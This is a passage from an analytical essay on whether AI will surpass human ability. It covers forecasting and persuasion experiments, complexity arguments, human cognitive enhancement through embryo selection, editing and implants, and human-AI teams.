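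Weather is a harder case because it is chaotic, which means small measurement errors grow until they spoil the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately would extend a useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend it by twenty. The real gains are smaller because errors on small scales grow faster, and meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. This limit applies to every forecaster, but people working without computers never came near it. Most of the remaining room for improvement lies between predicting tomorrow's temperature, which forecasters already do accurately, and predicting the temperature on a given day next year, which nobody can do beyond giving the seasonal average.

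### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some writers expect the difficulty of problems to keep machines near our level. For many kinds of problem, the computation needed for an exact answer grows enormously as the problem gets larger. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different routes, and each further city multiplies the number by twenty or more. These writers argue that if most important problems are like this, even a vastly better computer could solve only slightly larger ones than we can.

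In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that the theorems behind this argument are mostly about exact answers in the worst case, while people rarely need an exact answer or a guarantee for the worst case. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The theorems also ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which are exactly where machines and people differ.

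Machines can still overtake us even where the theorems apply in full. If each additional step doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more steps. But a player who can look 30 steps ahead will lose to one who can look 50 ahead. Gwern notes that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and machines have surpassed us at both.

He is answering, among others, Ramez Naam, who argued that intelligence would be hard to increase. In Naam's example, designing a mind takes effort proportional to the square of its intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is an objection to an intelligence explosion, but even the weaker successor would be 1.4 times as intelligent as the human team.

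### A prediction about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines have little room to outperform people at many real-world tasks, because people already perform close to the limit and most of the remaining error is due to chance. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing and that machines far outperform people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap.

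They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly against teams of humans with simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need care, because it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience.

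This prediction allows for machines to overtake people, because their lead could be too small to matter. But if the reasoning behind it is right, machines' progress should slow sharply once they are about as good as the best people. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* already describes the predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Experiments and tournaments in 2026 can be used to check both.

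### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuasion, with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

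The human persuaders had strong reasons to try, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations.

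| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

AI changed people's minds by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

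The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took a minute and a half, while the AI's had 294 words and took less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

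This result supports only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. For the same number of words, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, as one would expect if skilled people are near the limit of how persuasive a short message can be. But speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider irrelevant to most tasks, decided this one. The test itself caused some of the debaters' speed disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they worked alone. A team with a library of ready answers might do better.

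The prediction concerned persuading people to act against their own interests, which none of the experiments tested. The fourth experiment came closest, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had raised money for such causes professionally increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test of this kind, in which participants could give away £20, because people often give to charity willingly, and their objection also applies to this experiment.

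The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Machines have overtaken skilled individuals at persuading strangers by text, but that doesn't mean they would beat a friend, a doctor or a politician speaking face to face.

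### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Results in forecasting depend on the test. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025. The gap was not closing, though the margins of error overlap. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The professionals won again in the spring contest, according to the title of *FutureEval spring results*.

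On Metaculus, the professionals answered the same new questions as the bots and won. This gives some support to Good Judgment's complaint that the parity on ForecastBench depends on an old human baseline, although the people and questions on Metaculus were different from those on ForecastBench.

In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. A single tournament has few questions and a large field, so luck strongly affects who wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with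 the best people on political questions.

So far this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The best systems are about as good as the best people, and nobody has shown that they are meaningfully better. But we would see the same thing if machines were passing the human level on their way to something higher. Whether they go further depends on whether it is possible to do meaningfully better than the best people.

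One piece of evidence suggests there isn't much room to forecast better than people already do. For questions that come from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price, which is in effect a joint forecast by everyone who trades. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had improved on that price. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after he corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest to doing so were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, copying the market was nearly as good as any other method. But correcting for 527 tests also makes a small real advantage hard to detect, and traders who use AI may already have improved the price.

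Some AI forecasters claim to beat the markets. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, says that a $100,000 portfolio has grown by 6% since June, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, but when many people gamble, some of the biggest winners will have been mainly lucky.

Other evidence suggests that machine forecasters, at least, can still improve. In the Metaculus contest, a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone. If only chance had accounted for the best bot's errors, adding a weaker partner could not have helped. Teams of more than about ten bots did worse, so adding bots does not improve forecasts indefinitely. The Preseen forecaster also lists faults in his company's system that look repairable: it can't read some web pages that people can, and it sometimes misapplies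 probability or misses connections.

He thinks its main advantage is how much research it can do, and estimates that it does a week of his work in half an hour. For one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This kind of research reduces the error that looks like chance. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people forecast about as well as their information allows, but wrong about machines, which can gather more information. Preseen stands to profit if this is true, and the tournaments have yet to confirm a clear lead.

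Machines probably still trail the best human forecasters on some kinds of forecast. Conditional questions are one example. They ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as whether an election result would make a stock market crash more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still believe the best superforecasters are ahead.

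### Research without an answer key

Skilled people also outperform AI at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering either question.

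Two papers are a small sample, and the human baseline was high because the judges were specialists who had already worked on the question for their own paper. The result also covers only agents from one summer. It doesn't show a ceiling on progress, and neither did the bots' forecasting defeats in 2025.

It does fit the difference between fields with a quick check and fields without one. Experts may take weeks to judge whether an experiment was worth doing, and they may disagree. Models still have to learn that skill mostly from human examples and opinions, so human data is likely to limit them longest there.

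## If human intelligence is raised by biology or implants

People still outperform machines at open-ended research, and they might keep such leads if cognitive enhancement made them more capable. Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by genetic, medical, educational or technical means. If it works, the level of ability machines must reach to match people will rise.

Suppose machine intelligence is at 60 and rises 10 points a year, while human intelligence is at 100. If human intelligence stays fixed, machines catch up in 4 years. If it rises h points a year, the gap shrinks by 10 − h points a year, so machines catch up in 40/(10 − h) years. That is 4.4 years if humans gain 1 point a year, 8 if they gain 5, and 40 if they gain 9. If humans gain 10, machines never catch up.

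Machines can gain more than humans every year and still never catch up. Suppose humans start 40 points ahead and machines gain 10 points each year, while humans gain nothing in the first year, 5 points in the second, 7.5 in the third and so on. The gap then shrinks by 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on. These reductions never add up to more than 20, so humans stay at least 20 points ahead. Machines overtake humans only if the reductions add up to more than the original gap.

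The outcome also depends on whether humans or machines have the lower ceiling. If enhancement can't take humans beyond 120, machines that gain 10 points a year reach 120 in year six, however quickly humans got there. So if the human ceiling is lower, enhancement only delays the point at which machines overtake humans, provided machines keep approaching their own ceiling. If the machine ceiling is lower, machines may lead only temporarily. For example, if humans gain a point a year, machines on the earlier curve that levels off at 110 would pass them after 2.8 years, but humans would retake the lead shortly before year ten.

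The highest human chess rating rose by about 2 points a year between Kasparov's peak in 1999 and Carlsen's in 2014, while programs gained 37.6 points a year. At those rates, programs need about 6% longer to close any gap than they would if the highest human rating stayed fixed.

### Hawking's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Hawking hoped that genetic engineering would keep people ahead of machines, though he expected it to take a long time. According to The Independent, he also suggested wiring computers to the brain so that they would remain tools under human control.

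Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, welcomed the idea of connecting brains to computers but rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep up with machines. He wrote that engineering embryos would be "absurdly slow" because machines would surpass humans by the time the first engineered generation grew up. He argued that changing the genes of living adults wouldn't help enough either, because a brain built from DNA would always be slow and limited compared with an AI. He added that people have no quick way to copy knowledge from one brain to another.

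A rough calculation supports his point about delay. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 16.7 times in a 25-year generation, growing about 100,000-fold. At the return that Thompson and colleagues measured in chess, that growth adds about 1,210 rating points, slightly less than the gap between an average player and Kasparov. Machines don't become 100,000 times as intelligent, but they gain far more than any known genetic change could give an average player.

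Kurzweil also argued from the size of the genome, which he put at 23 million bytes once the repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word. This is weak evidence of a limit because, as he says himself, the brain organises itself into something millions of times more complex than the genome. The program that trains an AI model can also be short. His argument from the speed of neurons is better, because changing their connections would not make them signal as fast as electronics.

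A child conceived when Kurzweil wrote in 2001 would now be 24. Machines have passed people at many tasks since then, but not all, so a generation may not have been too long to wait for more intelligent adults, at least for the remaining tasks. But nobody knew then how to engineer a more intelligent child, and the wait can't begin until somebody does.

### Schooling, rising test scores and drugs

Schooling is the best-tested way to raise intelligence. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. The gain appears within a few years and seems to last, but rich countries already keep most young people in education until about 18, and each further year takes a year away from work. It is also unclear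 whether the gains from many extra years would simply add up.

Average scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn. Test publishers reset the average to 100 from time to time, which hides the rise. Genes can't change that fast, so researchers look to causes such as schooling, nutrition and health. Flynn doubted that general intelligence had risen as much as the scores, since the largest gains were on abstract puzzles.

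The trend has since reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian conscripts in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. Both trends also appeared among brothers, so a change in which families had children can't explain them. Human scores can therefore fall, which would let machines overtake sooner. In the example above, if human scores fell by a point a year, humans would lose their lead after 3.6 years.

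Drugs work within hours, but their effects are small. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved healthy adults' performance on mental tests by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ scale, these would be gains of about three and two points. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, people who took such drugs worked harder at packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity, but chose their moves less well. The philosopher David Pearce writes in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that the benefits of drugs, if any, don't accumulate from one dose to the next.

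### Choosing among embryos

Genetic enhancement is already sold as embryo selection, which does not alter any genes. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can read each one's DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

The average gain in IQ from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with a random one, is roughly

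gain = (expected best of n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and the first factor is how far the best of n random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for 10 embryos and 2.51 for 100. The standard deviation of IQ is 15. R² is the share of the variance in IQ among unrelated people that the score accounts for. The formula halves it because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among unrelated people.

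| R² | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Increasing R² and increasing the number of embryos both bring diminishing returns. Quadrupling R² only doubles the gain, and 1,000 embryos give little more than twice the gain of 10. R² also has a ceiling, because genes explain only part of the differences in IQ.

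The bottom row corresponds to the estimate in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed that the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and found that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. Such a gain requires a genetic score that captures these differences perfectly, which nobody had. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

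In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in mental ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated embryos from each pair. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo would raise IQ by about 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, and by about 3 points with ten.

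They also calculated how uncertain the result would be for a particular child. Even if the score explained 15% of the differences in IQ and everything else about the child's inheritance were known, the best of ten embryos from average parents would grow up to have an IQ of about 106, give or take 19, with roughly a one-in-four chance of being below average. Actual measurements of height show the same problem. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that in large families the child with the highest score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of cases.

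Companies now claim more. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus Genomics advertised "14 IQ points", but this is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. The company puts the best embryo's expected advantage over an average one at about 7 points. Nucleus says its score explains 19% of the differences in underlying ability between siblings. Putting that percentage into the formula gives 7.1 points.

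*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from the geneticist Sasha Gusev's newsletter The Infinitesimal, puts the maximum slightly lower. It assumes that a score built from common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families, and calculates a gain of 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. For comparison, a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they are retested a month later.

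These estimates use essentially the same statistics, so the dispute is mostly about R². Part of it is about measurement, since the 19% is corrected for the unreliability of the short reasoning test Nucleus used to check its score, while the 14% is uncorrected. The correction is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability rather than a test's errors, but it depends on a good estimate of those errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that such scores also have to be checked on siblings, because a score can predict well among strangers by picking up differences in wealth or ancestry.

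According to Freedom Bunker, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening of embryos at all.

Losses during IVF reduce the gains further. Some embryos fail to implant and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents can't always have the child they chose. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients and found feasible gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points with the scores available around 2016. Today's better scores would raise these figures, though older mothers usually have fewer embryos to choose from. According to Carmi Lab, also selecting for health reduces the gain in intelligence, since the best embryo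 for one trait is seldom the best for another. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another screening company, explains why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

How much enhancement raises the overall level of human intelligence depends on how many people take part. If everybody gained 7 IQ points, about four times as many people would score above 145, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If only 1% of children gained 7 points, the number above 145 would rise by about 3%. If those children were conceived today, they would turn 25 in the early 2050s.

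### Repeated selection and gene editing

Selection could achieve much more if it didn't have to wait for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each cycle might take six months or less. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that in theory this could raise a trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of one human generation.

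If each round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 in two and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. The children would still need some 25 years to grow up. They would be less closely related to the people raising them, since the method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding. A more basic problem is that biologists have not yet made eggs from human stem cells in a form that clinics could use, though they have made working eggs from mouse stem cells.

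Animal breeding suggests that the biological ceiling on human intelligence may be well above today's most intelligent people. At eight weeks old, commercial chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens suffer from leg and heart problems, and intelligence may be harder to increase safely than body weight.

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. Gwern's *Embryo editing* uses a 2015 study in which the largest effect of any variant was about 0.49 IQ points. Since about half of all embryos already have the better version, making that edit without first checking the embryo's DNA would add only 0.25 points on average. Even if every edit added 0.49 points, a gain of 15 points would take at least 31 successful edits, and most known variants have smaller effects.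 Some may have no effect themselves and only sit near variants that do.

Making many edits at once without damaging other genes is beyond current practice. Anomaly, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, says it "may be quite a few years away". He prioritizes making eggs in the laboratory, which would provide many more embryos to choose from. By the formula, going from 10 embryos to 100 would raise a gain of 7 points to less than 12 points.

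### Implants

An implant in an adult brain avoids the wait for a child to grow up, but so far surgeons have used implants mainly to restore lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. He produced roughly 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 for healthy speakers.

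A few experiments have tried to improve thinking itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for treatment. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while the patients remembered pictures correctly. Stimulating the region with similar patterns during later trials improved the patients' memory by a little over a third. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the result doesn't show that healthy people would gain as much.

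A faster connection might also add little. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. An implant that only replaced the keyboard would leave that limit in place. To raise the limit, it would have to do some of the thinking, and its user would then be relying on a machine much as someone with an AI tool does.

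Kurzweil had a more ambitious hope, that tiny robots in the brain would add trillions of connections and link neurons to computers. He expected even this to keep people level with AI only until about the middle of the century. By then, he wrote, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, the biological part of such a hybrid would be trivial. If so, human intelligence would keep up only because nearly all of it had become machine intelligence.

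### Whether a biological core sets the limit

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without Kurzweil's timetable. He accepts that enhanced people might discover further enhancements, which could start an intelligence explosion. But he expects the speed of biological processes, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit them as long as they keep a biological core. He therefore thinks such enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion. To match non-biological systems in the long run, people would probably have to replace their brains part by part or copy them into computers.

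Pearce has greater hopes for biology. He grants that improvement through successive generations of children would take hundreds or thousands of years. But he expects adults to edit their own genes later this century, grow new neurons and even reshape their skulls to hold larger brains. They would use specialised AI to test each change in simulation before making it. Better AI would allow better edits, and improved people would build better AI, so he predicts that humans will merge with machines rather than lose to them.

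This loop avoids the delay of a generation, but Pearce admits that proper trials of such edits in long-lived humans would take decades. He hopes that individuals will experiment on themselves without waiting, but we can learn little from an experiment on one person about how edits will affect the next, especially if each has changed different genes. The edits could also have dangerous side effects. In one of his own examples, mice with extra copies of a gene involved in learning did learn better, but they were also more sensitive to pain.

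Engineers can copy a program, test a change and undo it in an afternoon, so the AI in Pearce's loop should improve faster than the people do. Pearce replies in part that digital computers aren't conscious and that the fullest intelligence requires consciousness, but machine capability concerns only results, whether or not the machine is conscious. Chalmers's claim about a biological ceiling is therefore more plausible, though neither philosopher can say how far above today's people that ceiling lies.

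### Cleverer people may build cleverer machines

The discussion so far has assumed that human intelligence and machine capability change independently. But people design the machines, so a rise in human intelligence may also speed up machine progress.

In the earlier example, machines start at 60 and gain 10 points a year, while humans start at 100 and gain 1. If human gains don't affect machine progress, machines catch up after 4.4 years. If each point humans gain adds 0.2 points to the machines' yearly gain, machines catch up after 4.2 years. If it adds 0.5 points, they catch up after exactly 4 years, the same as if humans had never improved. If the effect is any larger, human enhancement makes machines catch up sooner than they would have without it.

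Steady enhancement, the one strategy that seemed safe, can also fail if smarter humans speed up machine progress. If humans start 40 points ahead and both humans and machines gain 10 points a year, humans keep that lead indefinitely. But if each point humans gain also adds 0.02 points to the machines' yearly gain, machines catch up after 20 years.

These rates are invented, and the real effect might be small, since AI research also depends on compute and money. But enhancement raises a person's general ability, including the ability to do AI research. Anyone who wants enhancement to preserve the human lead therefore has a reason to restrain AI research.

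### Stopping AI while people improve

Some writers want to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superhuman AI, mainly for safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop its development, and suggest using the time to make some people intelligent enough to work out how to build it safely.

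Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the same institute, has surveyed methods that might produce many people who are exceptionally good at hard problems. He favours genetic methods and thinks drugs and better schooling give too little. The plan doesn't require people to improve faster than machines can, because a halt would stop machines from improving. It also doesn't aim to keep people ahead forever. If it succeeded, machines might still overtake humans later, but under better conditions.

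The plan's greatest practical weakness is the time it needs. A genetic programme would take at least 25 years after the method works, and chips would keep improving unless the halt covered them too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware increases the computing power a given sum can buy 1.5-fold each year. At that rate, the same sum would buy about 25,000 times as much after 25 years, and a small company could afford a forbidden training run that only a large one can afford today. Yudkowsky and Soares would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, but governments would have to keep this up for decades and tighten it as algorithms improved. A halt would also delay any benefits the machines might have brought, for example in medicine.

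Greater intelligence also probably would not make people more careful. The researchers now building the most powerful AI systems are already highly intelligent, and they disagree about the danger. Enhanced people might find a safe method, or a way round the ban. Pearce thinks the gravest threat comes from human nature, with its readiness for violence, so in his view raising intelligence alone would not address the main problem.

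The first ethical objections concern the children. Parents already make large decisions for children who can't consent, but here they would be testing a new technique whose effects the child would live with for life. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with the risk of autism and anorexia. Children born through a programme meant to rescue the world might also face heavy pressure to work on that goal, whatever they wanted to do with their lives.

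Enhancement also reminds many people of eugenics, the movement whose policies led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. Defenders answer that parents would now choose freely, while the old eugenics relied on the state. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. He criticises the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who judge enhancement by its consequences but also want to leave the choice to individuals. In his view, if producing more capable children matters as much as they think, their theory does little to protect parents who refuse. The objection is stronger against a plan that humanity's survival is supposed to depend on, because governments could cite those stakes to justify considerable pressure.

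Embryo screening may not benefit everyone equally. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a woman who paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, and IVF itself is expensive. Governments could subsidise both, as they do schools. Subsidies alone wouldn't make the benefits equal, though, because researchers have built the scores mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, and the scores predict considerably less well for everyone else.

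## If humans think together with machines

People can already become more capable by using machines, without waiting for better genes or implants. Some conclude that machines can never overtake humans, because a person with a machine, such as a calculator, can do whatever the machine can do.

### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

This reply is most persuasive if a tool can be part of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that it can. In the computer game Tetris, one of their examples, players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape as fast as the button does, we would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers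 see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

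Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable. People always have their brains with them but may leave a calculator at home. They answer that a tool only has to be reliably available when needed, and that the brain also loses abilities during sleep or drunkenness. An AI assistant on a phone might be reliable enough, although its user could lose it if a company closed the service.

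Someone who believes that only brains think could reverse the argument and deny that the implant is part of the mind. But we don't have to settle this to decide whether machines overtake humans. Even if a machine is part of a person, it may perform better alone than the two together. For example, a chess program that needs a beginner's approval for every move would play better without the beginner.

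### Three comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and an AI system alone 73%. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time.

The machine therefore beat unaided people by 18 points. People with the machine beat unaided people by 14 points but lost to the machine alone by 4. So AI has overtaken people at this task and has also made them better at it.

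One reply is that people will use the machines too, so even if machines can beat unaided people, they can't beat people who have the same machines. Productivity surveys, like the one in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, can't test this claim, because they compare people who use AI with people who don't.

Clark and Chalmers observe that a person with a tool performs worse if we take the tool away, as he would if we removed part of his brain. We can also remove the person and keep the tool. In the hotel experiment, removing the AI lowered performance by 14 points, while removing the people raised it by 4.

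### The argument that a person can always defer

In principle, a person with a machine should never do worse than the machine, because they can always accept its answer, and they do better whenever they correct a mistake. But this holds in practice only if they know when to defer and can decide without taking any time.

Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person overrides 20 of its answers. Six overrides correct a mistake, and 14 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Together they get 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 right, eight fewer than the machine alone.

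This person isn't careless. He corrected six of the machine's ten mistakes, whereas 20 answers chosen at random would have included only two on average. He still did harm because most of the machine's answers were already right, so his changes spoiled more answers than they fixed.

In general, let m be the share of questions the machine gets right, d the share of its mistakes that the person corrects and f the share of its right answers that he spoils. Their joint score is

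m + d(1 − m) − fm

so he helps only if d/f is greater than m/(1 − m). In the example, d is 0.6 and f is 14/90, which makes him about 3.9 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. The table shows how he would do with worse and better machines.

| Machine alone | d/f needed to help | Machine with this person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 77% |
| 80% | 4 | just under 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 82% |
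| 99% | 99 | 84% |

The person overriding the machines improves the weakest one by 7 points and makes the best one 15 points worse. As machines improve, he has to become much better at judging them or override them less often. If he never overrides them, he can only match them.

The deferral argument also fits badly with the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he automatically trusts what he reads in it. Someone who trusted an AI this way would never correct it, so they would add nothing to its accuracy.

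Checking also takes time. If a machine answers in one second and a person needs a minute to check each answer, the machine alone can answer sixty times as many questions as the two together. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over debaters came largely from its speed. The AI would lose much of that advantage if a debater had to read and approve each message.

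### Human-computer chess teams

In "freestyle" chess, players may use computers however they like. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large online freestyle events from 2005 to 2008. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, the abstract of a talk at the Hebrew University, human-computer teams in these tournaments outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. Players said they had worked out where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall than any human.

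The best chess program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, but teams of humans and programs seem to have kept a lead over programs alone for a while after that. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains how they lost it. The human usually contributed little chess judgement and mainly decided which program to follow when several disagreed. Eventually the programs became so strong that this no longer helped. Strong programs with very different designs have since made the choice useful again, but machines have also acquired the skill of knowing when to defer, and another program now makes the choice.

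People may still contribute in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and are allowed to use computers. The LessWrong forum post *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that they help by telling the computer which lines to analyse. This is plausible, because no computer can examine every line and the slow pace leaves time to consult a person. But the post's main evidence is that people still play correspondence chess. That doesn't show that they improve on the computer's play, since people also still run races although cars are faster.

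### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro and colleagues looked beyond chess, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). On an IQ scale, these differences are about 10 points and 3 points. The second comparison slightly understates how well teams do, because the better of two measured scores is often partly due to luck.

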